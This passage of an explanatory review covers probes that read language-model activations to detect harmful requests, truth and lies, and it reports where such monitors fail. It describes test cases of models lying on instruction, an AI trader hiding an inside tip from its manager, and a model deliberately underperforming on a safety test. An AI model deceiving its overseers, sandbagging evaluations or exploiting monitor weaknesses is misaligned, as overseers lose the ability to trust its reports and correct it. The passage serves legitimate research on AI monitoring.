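Pooling helped less with the problem in the opening example. In conversations whose harmful purpose became clear only over several turns, mean pooling missed 63% of cases, attention 36% and the windowed method 26%. The windowed method also flagged 11% of similar but harmless conversations about security. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer harmful conversations (14%) but flagged more of the harmless ones (20%).

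A detector that runs while the model is writing needs a verdict at every token. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained such a probe at Anthropic to detect harmful exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It averages the scores of the latest 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (s_t + s_{t−1} + … + s_{t−15}) / 16

Each training label describes a whole exchange, and this causes difficulty at the start. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training pushes the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the shared paragraph, because half of its labels are "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token by the current score:

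loss = Σ w_t · error_t, where w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ exp(z̄_j)

If the average score is −4 in the opening paragraph and 3 in the harmful part, a token in the harmful part has e⁷, or about 1,100, times as much weight as one in the opening. Scoring the opening as harmless therefore adds almost nothing to the training loss. A confident harmful score in an exchange labelled harmless still adds a large penalty. The formula resembles softmax pooling, but it weights errors during training instead of combining the scores into one.

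Removing either the averaging or the weighting made the probe miss more harmful exchanges, and removing both made it miss the most. The complete probe almost matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a separate language model. The researchers limited inputs in these tests to 20,000 tokens, so the results do not show how well the method would work at the lengths used in the Gemini experiment. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

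### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

A monitor for harmful requests could work by detecting that the model is about to refuse, but it would be of little use for catching the harmful requests that the model is about to answer. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to distinguish the signal that a request is harmful from the signal that the model is about to refuse.

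In a chatbot's input, a few fixed tokens after the user's message mark the start of the model's turn. Zhao and colleagues noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests when these tokens were missing, so they compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last fixed token before the reply. At both positions, the model has read the whole request.

They first computed the average activations of harmful requests that the model refused and of harmless requests that it accepted. Then they checked which average the exceptions resembled. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to the other harmful ones, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the other harmless ones. Just before the reply, the activations instead grouped by whether the model would refuse.

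The difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the end of the instruction gives a harmfulness direction. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was about 0.1 in Llama 2, so the two are nearly at right angles. But steering along either one made models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals could not show whether the directions had different meanings.

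To separate them, Zhao and colleagues added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. They told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so that recognising harm required a word of agreement instead of a word of refusal. Examples from Zhao and colleagues show the outcomes:

| Request | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
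|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction generally changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The cake example alone is weak evidence about the refusal direction, since a direction with no effect would also leave the answer at "No". The bomb example is more informative because adding the refusal direction made the model deny that building a bomb could cause harm. This suggests that the direction promotes words such as "No" and "Sorry" regardless of what they mean in context.

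A reader of Zhao and colleagues' online post objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. They agreed that the refusal direction may produce refusing words without representing the idea of declining. They also reported that harmfulness directions differ between kinds of harm more than refusal directions do. The post *harmfulness directions in olmo* similarly reports that kinds of harm do not share a single direction in OLMo.

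The steering test shows that the two directions affect the answer differently, but not that the harmfulness direction represents harm in the ordinary sense. Steering along a direction for alarming vocabulary could also make a model answer "Certainly" when someone asks whether a cake is dangerous.

Zhao and colleagues used the first position to build a detector called Latent Guard. At each layer it compares the activation *h* with the harmful average μ₊ and the harmless average μ₋, using cosine similarity:

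score = average over layers of [cos(h, μ₊) − cos(h, μ₋)]

The classifier flags a request if the score is zero or more. It reportedly performed as well as or better than Llama Guard 3, a model trained specifically to classify harmful text.

### Trigger words and instruction patterns

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that probes for harmful requests mostly learn vocabulary and phrasing. They trained simple classifiers on the last token's activation to separate harmful prompts from ordinary instructions or questions. The classifiers were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections, but recognised between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two new collections of harmful prompts.

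These low accuracies may exaggerate the failure. Accuracy depends on a fixed cut-off, and every prompt in the two new collections was harmful. If the classifiers' scores had all shifted downwards, they could have missed every prompt while still ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a single cut-off, would show whether the cut-off was badly placed or the information was lost.

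Wang and colleagues then ran several controls to find out what the classifiers had learned:

- *Word counts.* A classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on the original collections, and usually above 95%. As with the probes for a user's age, high accuracy therefore doesn't show that a probe detects more than the wording.
- *Harmless replacements.* GPT-4o replaced the harmful words and kept the grammar, so that a request to make a bomb became one to make bread. The probes still called 63% to 92% of these harmless requests malicious.
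- *Paraphrases.* GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless requests without changing their meaning. The probes now classified 83% to 100% of them correctly.
- *Alarming words.* On harmless questions with violent vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process, the probes raised false alarms 40% to 80% of the time.

The replacements and paraphrases are both harmless, so the change in the probe's output must come from the phrasing. One weakness is that GPT-4o had to choose replacements that looked or sounded like the originals. This could produce odd sentences, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", which a probe may misclassify for reasons unrelated to harm.

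The same models were 96.5% to 100% accurate when the researchers asked them directly whether prompts were safe. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise harm but that the probes fail to use this ability. Word counts also did well on these collections, so the accuracy of the direct answers is weaker evidence of understanding than it appears.

The critique applies most strongly to probes whose harmful and harmless examples come from unrelated collections. The original Latent Guard is one such probe, since it compares lists of harmful requests largely with ordinary instructions. Harmful requests that the model accepts may be grouped with those it refuses at the end of the instruction because they are phrased alike, so the grouping does not prove that the model recognises harm. The critique applies less to the steering test, which measures a change in the model's answer, but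 the steering direction came from the same kind of comparison.

The stakes probe is less vulnerable because GPT-4o wrote both classes of message, the researchers removed obvious giveaway words, and the test sets came from elsewhere. The false alarm over "emergency" shows that the probe still depends somewhat on particular words. Running a word-count classifier on all six test sets would measure how much.

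The Gemini probes were trained on harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how a past data breach happened. On new questions of this kind, the windowed probe raised false alarms 6.7% of the time, compared with 14.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both missed 8.6% of short harmful requests. These false-alarm rates are far below the 40% to 80% that Wang and colleagues found, which suggests that training on closely matched examples can prevent many of these false alarms. The two tests use different questions and models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

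### A retest on fifteen models

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested both the separation of harm from refusal and the usefulness of the harm signal. To test the separation, they took prompts that one model refused and another answered. For models A and B, let π_AB be the AUROC with which A's harm score predicts A's own refusals on these prompts, and π_BA the same for B. Their statistic is

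Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

If both models' scores depend only on the prompt and rank the prompts identically, then the better that ranking fits A's refusals, the worse it fits B's, by the same amount. For example, if π_AB is 0.7, then π_BA is 0.3 and Π is 0. If each score follows its own model's decisions, Π is positive.

For Latent Guard, Π was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 just before the reply, compared with 0.45 for the model's own probability of beginning with a refusal word. This supports Zhao and colleagues' claim that the two positions carry different signals. However, a signal can be independent of refusal and still depend on wording, because two models that respond to the same alarming words would also give a Π of 0.

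Mishra and colleagues therefore tested detectors on 2,248 prompts, reworded so that harmful requests looked more innocent and harmless ones more alarming. They trained the probes and text classifiers on the same 2,000 examples of each class. They set each detector's cut-off to give as many false alarms as the model's own refusals. Those refusals caught 32% of the harmful prompts.

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
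|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, end of instruction | 0.65 | 24% |
| Linear probe, end of instruction | 0.81 | 32% |
| Word-count classifier | 0.75 | 24% |
| Classifier on general-purpose text embeddings | 0.79 | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 40% |

*Text embeddings* are lists of numbers that summarise a text's meaning, produced here by a separate, much smaller model. The linear probe did better than word counts but was almost no better than the embeddings overall. It was clearly better on harmful requests that came with a justification, where its AUROC was 0.11 higher. The activations therefore contain some useful information that the embedding classifier did not learn from the same examples, but the probe needed the full training set to use it.

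Moving the original Latent Guard to the last token before the reply raised the share it caught to 44%, more than the model's refusals or Llama Guard 3 caught. But its scores there tracked whether the model would refuse, and it did no better than detectors designed to read refusal. Part of its apparent gain arose because the researchers counted refusals by searching replies for standard phrases. They checked 135 replies to harmful prompts that this search had counted as answers, and only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words. A detector that reads the coming refusal can catch these replies, but it offers little protection when the model fully complies.

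## Whether a model represents a statement as true

"The city of Paris is in France" is true. Adding "not" makes it false, even though no individual word is false. Truth belongs to the whole statement because it depends on how the words fit together and on a fact outside the text.

Researchers have looked for truth in a model's activations by training probes on statements that people have labelled true or false. A successful probe could be detecting any of three things:

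- *The statement is true.* This is a fact about the world, so a probe can detect it only as far as the model has learned it.
- *The model believes it.* The model represents the statement as true and relies on that in its answers. If its training text put a small town in the wrong country, the model may believe something false.
- *People commonly say it.* "Goldfish have a three-second memory" is common and false. "Ninety-one is larger than fifty-four" is true, but hardly anyone writes it.

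All three probably hold for the statement about Paris, so a probe's success on such statements cannot show which one it detects.

### Early probes and the word "not"

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They recorded a model's activation at the end of each statement and trained a small neural network to tell from it whether the statement was true, testing each time on a topic left out of training. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama-2-7b. Asking OPT directly, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, gave only 54%, barely better than guessing.

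The classifier did more than detect familiar sentences. OPT gives "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates", partly because the first sentence is shorter. But the classifier gave the first sentence a 3% chance of being true and the second 62%.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the experiment on a Llama model with about 33 billion parameters, then added "not" to some of the test statements. The classifiers were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts, depending on the layer, but only 37% to 41% accurate on the negated facts. When they added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%.

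An accuracy below 50% means that the classifiers tended to call true negations false and false negations true. One explanation uses two directions, which Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed in *Truth is Universal*. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be 1 for a statement without "not" and −1 for a statement with it. The activation is then roughly

h = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

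where μ is an average, t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a direction along which truth has the opposite sign in negated statements. Suppose a probe's weights give a reading of 1 along t_G and 2 along t_P. A true statement without "not" reads 1 + 2 = 3, and a false one reads −3. But "The city of Paris is not in Australia", which is true, reads 1 − 2 = −1, so the probe calls it false. Training on statements without "not" cannot prevent this error, because the two directions always agree on them. By separating the directions, *Truth is Universal* reached 94% accuracy on simple statements.

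Levinstein and Herrmann also tested contrast-consistent search, a method without labels that Collin Burns and others introduced in 2022. It takes a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and trains a probe *p* to minimise

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is near 0. However, a probe that outputs 1 for every statement without "not" and 0 for every statement with it gets a perfect score, even though it contains no information about truth. At two of the three layers tested, the probes did almost exactly this. Their accuracy was between 50% and 57%.

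Even an accurate probe may not detect a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle always gives bad stock advice. This person makes excellent forecasts by reversing the advice, but the uncle does not believe those forecasts or use them when he invests. Similarly, a probe can extract accurate information that the model never uses in that form.

Herrmann and Levinstein's later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), proposes four criteria for a representation to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The probes that fail on "not" are incoherent because they can classify both a statement and its negation as true. Uniformity requires the representation to work the same way across topics, and use requires it to affect what the model does.

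### The geometry of truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested uniformity and use in Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote simple statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means and which of two numbers is larger. They also made negated versions, and joined pairs of statements about cities with "and" or "or". As harder tests, they used three noisier collections of statements from earlier work.

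Another dataset, called "likely", consists of text that does not state facts. Each passage ends with either the model's most probable next token or its hundredth most probable. A probe trained on this dataset learns to detect probable text. Testing it on negated statements shows whether detecting probable text is the same as detecting truth, because probable negated statements are often false. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the statement false. The correlation between probability and truth was −0.63 for the negated city statements, compared with 0.85 for the same statements without negation.

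To find where to read truth, Marks and Tegmark used activation patching. They gave the model two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from a prompt about Toronto. Three sets of positions changed the answer:

1. The name of the city, where the activations probably represent Chicago or Toronto.
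2. The last word of the statement and the full stop after it.
3. The end of the prompt, where the model is about to produce "TRUE" or "FALSE".

The probes use the full stop because it comes after the whole statement but before the question. The full stop so seems to act as a summary token, like the commas that store sentiment. The largest model used it this way for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish words.

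Larger models had a more general representation of truth. In the 7-billion-parameter model, number comparisons grouped by superficial features, such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13-billion model, true and false statements separated, but "larger than" and "smaller than" statements did so in opposite directions. In the 70-billion model, they separated in the same direction. In the two larger models, probes trained only on both kinds of number comparison classified the Spanish translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy.

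Probes trained on probable text did worse than chance on datasets where probable statements tend to be false. This is good evidence that the models represent something more than probability. But Marks and Tegmark used uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that they cannot use their data to distinguish truth from what people commonly believe.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests why a model trained only to predict text would represent truth. True statements tend to occur near other true ones, and false statements near other false ones, so a model can predict the next statement better if it represents whether the preceding text is true or false. A one-layer toy model trained on such data first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly. A signal learned this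 way might track the reliability of the surrounding text as well as the truth of a single statement.

### The normalised indirect effect

Marks and Tegmark next tested whether changing the activations along a probe's direction would change the model's judgement. They measured the judgement as the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". The *normalised indirect effect* is the share of the gap between false and true statements that an intervention closes:

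NIE = (S − F) / (T − F)

Here *F* is the average reading for false statements, *T* is the average for true statements, and *S* is the average for false statements after steering. Suppose that false statements read −0.6, true ones read 0.4, and steering moves the false ones to −0.1. Then

NIE = (−0.1 + 0.6) / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.5

An effect of 0 means steering did nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model judged false statements to be true as confidently as true ones. In the example, the average is still below zero, so the model still slightly favours "FALSE". An effect of 0.5 does not mean that half of the judgements changed. For steering from true to false, *T* and *F* swap places and *S* is the average for the steered true statements.

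The researchers steered the model at the last word and the full stop of statements about Spanish words. They scaled each direction so that adding it would change its probe's output for the average false training statement to the output for the average true one.

| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
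| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Probable text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Probable text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

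The two kinds of truth probe, difference of means and logistic regression, classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but difference of means was much better at changing whether the 13-billion-parameter model treated a statement as true or false. Its advantage was smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, where logistic regression was slightly better at making the model treat true statements as false.

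Marks and Tegmark attribute the gap to how each method handles other features. Suppose truth moves an activation by (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones. A second feature, such as how formal the statement is, varies widely along (0.6, 0.8), independently of truth. The difference of means is (2, 0), because the second feature averages out. Logistic regression chooses the direction (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the second feature, so formality does not affect the classification.

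This tilt is ideal for reading whether a statement is true but poor for steering the model. The logistic regression direction becomes (1.28, −0.96) when scaled as in the experiment. If the model's later layers read truth along (1, 0), adding this vector closes only 1.28/2 = 64% of the gap, while adding the difference of means closes all of it.

A large effect doesn't prove that a direction represents truth. Difference of means on probable text gave effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13-billion-parameter model, even though probes trained on that text classified truth poorly. Probability and truth are correlated at 0.95 among the Spanish statements, which may explain part of this, but Marks and Tegmark leave the question open. The model was also explicitly asked for a verdict, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the direction when it writes ordinary text.

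### Instructions to answer wrongly

When a model answers honestly, its answer matches what it represents as true, so a probe could be detecting either one. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu et al., 2025) separated the two by telling models to answer incorrectly. Each prompt asked for "True" or "False" about a statement under one of three instructions. The truthful instruction was to be honest and assess the statement correctly, the deceptive one was to be dishonest and assess it incorrectly, and the neutral one did not ask for either.

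On simple statements, changing the instruction from truthful to deceptive lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 97% to 10% and that of Gemma-2-9B from 98% to 16%. These two models therefore usually gave the wrong answer, as instructed. Other models obeyed less often. Llama-3.1-70B was still right 60% of the time, and Mistral-7B 92%. (A note to the results describes the deceptive figures as probe accuracies, but the discussion treats them as the models' own answers.)

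Long and colleagues then trained probes on activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with a separate probe for each model, instruction and layer. Each probe used the activation at the last token before the model replied to predict the answer that the instruction called for. The probes predicted it well under all three instructions. Accuracy peaked around layer 14 of 32 in Llama and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma.

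They also used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few active features from many thousands. In Llama, the average features under the truthful and neutral instructions were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The average features under the deceptive instruction differed sharply from both, especially between layers 10 and 16. Some features were active almost exclusively under one instruction. This shift may partly reflect the wording of the prompt, since a feature that detects the word "dishonest" would also be active only under the deceptive instruction.

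Long and colleagues suggest that the model preserves the facts and that later layers switch the answer, though they say their probes cannot prove this. The probes also cannot show whether the activations contain the belief or the answer, because a model that obeys the instruction to deceive always answers the opposite of what it believes. Even if the activations contained only the belief, a probe trained on deceptive answers would learn the same direction with the sign reversed and predict the answers just as well.

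A better test is to train a probe under the truthful instruction and apply it unchanged under the deceptive one. The probe will still score true statements higher, with an AUROC near 1, if it detects belief, but its AUROC will fall towards 0 if it detects the coming answer. Activations just before the reply usually already reflect the model's answer, as in the experiments on harmfulness and refusal, so the end of the statement is a better place to look for belief. Even there, an instruction before the statement can affect the activation.

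Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, read Long's result as evidence that probes track the instructed output instead of the truth, but their own experiment gave a less clear result. They told Llama-3.3-70B to pretend to be a dishonest person and followed the instruction with true or false statements. They counted the true statements as lies because the user would expect falsehoods. A probe that tracked literal truth should therefore have an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked whether the statement met the user's expectation should have an AUROC near 1. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither reliably.

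### One direction or many

Recent tests have given conflicting results on whether one truth direction works in all cases. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on each of five kinds of statement (definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements) and found that each probe worked well on the other four kinds. But the probes failed on sycophantic answers, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user.

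The results for negation depend on the model and the layer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) argues that the failure on "not" is due more to the model than to the probe, and tests this on six topics in Llama models of increasing ability. It counts any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, which is a low threshold. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) summarises the earlier paper's findings as strong transfer across simple logical changes and weaker transfer to harder question sets.

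Poulis and colleagues followed the effect through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on new statements of the same form. But between layers 4 and 10, its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning it almost always scored false ones higher than true ones. At layer 7, the direction that reverses with "not" accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. The two were equal at layer 12, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated and the same probe worked on negations. This does not explain the original failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann used the last few layers of an older model.

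How well the probe works depends less on a statement's logical form than on the number of steps needed to check it. At layer 25, the probe also worked on two city statements joined by "and", but it did not work well on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on such lists had an AUROC of 0.82, so the activations contain information about whether the count is right. But a probe trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57 on the longer lists. Part of this drop may be due to the length of the statements rather than the number of steps.

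A probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" transferred well to the city statements, with an average AUROC of 0.96. This rose to 1.0 when the prompt asked whether each statement was correct. But for city statements, the truth direction with the question was almost at right angles to the direction without it. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) likewise concludes that truth representations depend on superficial resemblance to familiar text. Its tests changed the wording of statements but not the number of steps needed to check them.

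Results are least favourable for a slightly different property, whether a model's own answer to a question is correct. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on seven collections of questions. The probes transferred between collections of general-knowledge questions, but not between those and biology or mathematics. A probe trained on six collections together did not work well on the seventh. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared correctness directions from three sets of questions in five small models, and no pair had a cosine similarity above 0.31.

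Low cosine similarity is weaker evidence of separate directions than it seems. Ying and colleagues point out that activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, where a difference between two probes has no effect on their output. They therefore weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data:

similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

The probes *a* = (1, 3) and *b* = (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8. If the activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, with no correlation between the two, the probes' weighted similarity is 99.91/100.09, or 0.998, and they rank almost every example in the same order. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer, while the ordinary similarity explained 56%. This weakens the argument based on angles between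 probes, but Azizian's probes also failed when he and his colleagues applied them to new tasks.

Ying and colleagues propose that there are both general and specific truth directions. A probe that they trained on all their datasets at once did well on every one, including the sycophantic answers. So one direction can separate true from false across all these cases, even though training on a single case doesn't find it. But because the training data covered every case, the probe may combine several specific signals into one score. That would not help with a kind of falsehood missing from the training data, which is what Azizian and colleagues tested.

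The general direction also did worse at steering. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a plausible wrong answer. On average, the specific directions multiplied this ratio by about 1.05, while the general direction multiplied it by about 0.93, making the model slightly less truthful. These effects are small, and directions trained on facts have an advantage on factual questions. Still, the direction that best detects many kinds of falsehood may not be one that the model uses to choose its answers.

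## Whether a model is lying

Suppose a user asks two chatbots whether they secretly promote a company called Bird Labs, and both say no. A developer has trained the first to steer customers towards Bird Labs and to deny doing so, while the second has no such goal. Only the first is lying, but nobody can tell that from reading the answers because they are the same.

A *lie* here is a statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not it is. If a shop shuts at six but a model believes it shuts at eight, the model is lying when it tells a customer that the shop shuts at six. Deception is broader because a model can also mislead someone with true statements, though many definitions of deception require an intention to mislead.

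A probe for what a model represents as true could detect lies if it worked on the model's own statements. But researchers have mostly tested these probes on public facts, which anyone can look up. There is no comparable reference for checking what a model represents as true about its own goals.

### Deciding which statements are lies

Researchers need examples they know are lies to train or test a lie detector. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that such examples are scarce. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a model tries to cause a false belief to achieve something, and describes several ways an apparent case of it can be something else.

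A model's false answer can be a reflex rather than a lie. An opossum plays dead without any plan to fool a predator. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned a reflex, with no aim of making Alice believe anything. To tell a reflex from a lie, researchers have to vary the circumstances. If a dog whines at the door when it only wants to play, and keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors and isn't trying to deceive its owner.

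Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is lying. In one test, the model is told that it is a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House after a security incident. The President then asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also described itself snapping to attention and holding his gaze. The test counts this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues think the model was treating the prompt as a fiction exercise, in which case its false assurance wasn't a lie.

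A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have this effect. They conclude that being told it was Qwen probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its claim was a mistake and not a lie.

Detecting lies, unlike detecting strategic deception, doesn't require proving intent, but all three problems remain in some form. Smith and colleagues attribute a belief to a model to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour. We can compare what people say with what they do, but a chatbot in an ordinary conversation does little except make statements, so when two statements conflict, it may be unclear which one reflects its belief.

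Published labels can also be wrong because the answer key is wrong. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had a language model check the key for a well-known set of lies, in which models give wrong answers to questions about dangerous science. The checking model disagreed with the key on 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the supposedly honest answers. If the key is wrong, an answer labelled a lie may be correct, and a perfect detector would be marked wrong for classifying it as honest.

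### Probes trained on paired instructions

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, developed a method that many later studies use as their starting point. Cooney and colleagues describe it as follows:

1. Take factual statements from the collection of Azaria and Mitchell, and cut off the last five words of each.
2. Put the unfinished statements after instructions to be honest or to be deceptive.
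3. At one layer, train a linear probe on the last five tokens to tell the two instructions apart.
4. To judge a new response, score each of its tokens and average the scores.
5. Set the cut-off so that the probe flags 1% of ordinary, harmless responses.

Pairing the instructions keeps the probe from relying on the words of the response. However, the training label is based on whether the instruction was deceptive, so a response can be labeled deceptive without containing a complete statement, let alone a false one.

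The researchers tested their probes on Llama-3.3-70B in settings unlike the training data. In one, an AI trader acts on an inside tip and then hides this from its manager. In another, a model deliberately does badly on a safety test. According to Bajwa and Poesio, logistic regression was the best method for telling deceptive responses from unrelated ones. Smith and colleagues criticize the insider-trading test because its prompt gives the model an elaborate role as a trading bot called Alpha, so the model may be playing a character who lies.

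The probe reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the cut-off at the top 1% of individual tokens in harmless responses, instead of the top 1% of response averages as described in the method. When they corrected the error, the share caught in a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

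This could inflate the result if, for example, the highest-scoring harmless responses are short. Suppose that 97 of 100 harmless responses have 300 tokens each, all scoring about 0, and the other three have 10 tokens each, all scoring 5. A cut-off just above 0 flags only 30 of the 29,130 tokens, far fewer than 1%, but it flags 3% of responses. To flag at most 1% of responses, the cut-off must be above 5, and the probe will then miss more lies.

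The probes also raise false alarms when the cut-off is right. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which argues for stronger evidence in research on human-like failures of AI, tested two of the original probes on honest text that resembles deception. The probes often flagged sarcasm, personas, recitation and translation as deceptive. As the paper notes, the probes' creators acknowledge that the probes can respond to the topic of deception instead of to deception itself.

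*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) isolates the effect of the instruction by inserting the same kind of non-answer, which can't be a lie, after both honest and deceptive instructions. Probes still distinguished the two kinds of instruction. A high AUROC on paired instructions therefore doesn't show that a probe detects lies.

This matters most when a model lies without an instruction to do so. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.98 for a detector on Llama-3.3-70B, but only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive responses in that test were spontaneous. On these, two versions of the detector scored 0.72 and 0.53. The overall figure can hide such a failure almost completely. If a detector scores 0.99 on instructed lies and 0.72 on the 4.2% that are spontaneous, its overall AUROC is

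0.958 × 0.99 + 0.042 × 0.72 = 0.979

### Removing one deception direction after another

The probes described so far rely on one direction to detect deception. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) tested how many directions contain information about deception. They asked six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to argue for a correct or an incorrect answer to exam questions on subjects such as nutrition, law and ethics. They trained linear probes on the last token to tell the two kinds of argument apart. Accuracy was close to chance in the smallest models, 70% to 80% in the larger ones, and above 90% in a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason.

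Next they used *iterative null-space projection*. A probe's null space is the set of activations that give it a reading of zero, and the method repeatedly moves every activation into the null space of the latest probe:

1. Train a linear probe, and scale its weight vector to length one to get *u*.
2. Use directional ablation to remove *u* from every stored activation.
3. Train a new probe on what is left.
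4. Repeat until new probes do no better than guessing.

One round of removal hardly hurt the probes on the larger models. The probes fell to chance accuracy after about 20 rounds in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen, and after nearly 100 in Qwen 14B and the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Boxo and colleagues conclude that the models encode deception along many directions.

The directions could stand for many concepts. A bad argument may contain an exaggeration, a factual error and a gap in the logic, and the model may also represent the instruction to defend the wrong answer. Each of these would help a probe. Alternatively, the directions could all stand for one concept, with the model storing the same information in several groups of numbers. A probe relies most on the cleanest copy, and when that copy is removed, the next probe uses a noisier one.

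The number of rounds also depends on how researchers fit the probes. In the example used for truth, the averages for true and false statements differed by (2, 0), but logistic regression chose u = (0.8, −0.6) to avoid an unrelated feature. If deception behaves in the same way, removing this direction leaves part of the difference between the averages:

(2, 0) − 1.6 × (0.8, −0.6) = (0.72, 0.96)

A second probe can still use this remainder, though less accurately, so one concept stored along one direction takes two rounds to remove. Removing the difference of means would have made the two averages equal in one step. Nearly 100 is therefore the number of logistic regression probes, and the number of concepts could be much smaller.

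Comparing the probes' scores on individual examples would help decide between the explanations. Probes for different concepts should catch different lies, while probes for copies of one concept should rank the same examples in roughly the same order. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) makes a related comparison in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, using probes trained on different types of deception. Some pairs of scores rose and fell together, some were unrelated, and some moved in opposite directions. This favours the explanation that there are several concepts, although the probes could also have picked up differences in the wording of the training prompts.

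Boxo and colleagues caution that arguing for a wrong answer on request may not be real deception. Arguments for wrong answers also read differently from arguments for right ones, so a probe could do well by detecting poor reasoning rather than what the model believes.

### Three ways to establish a belief

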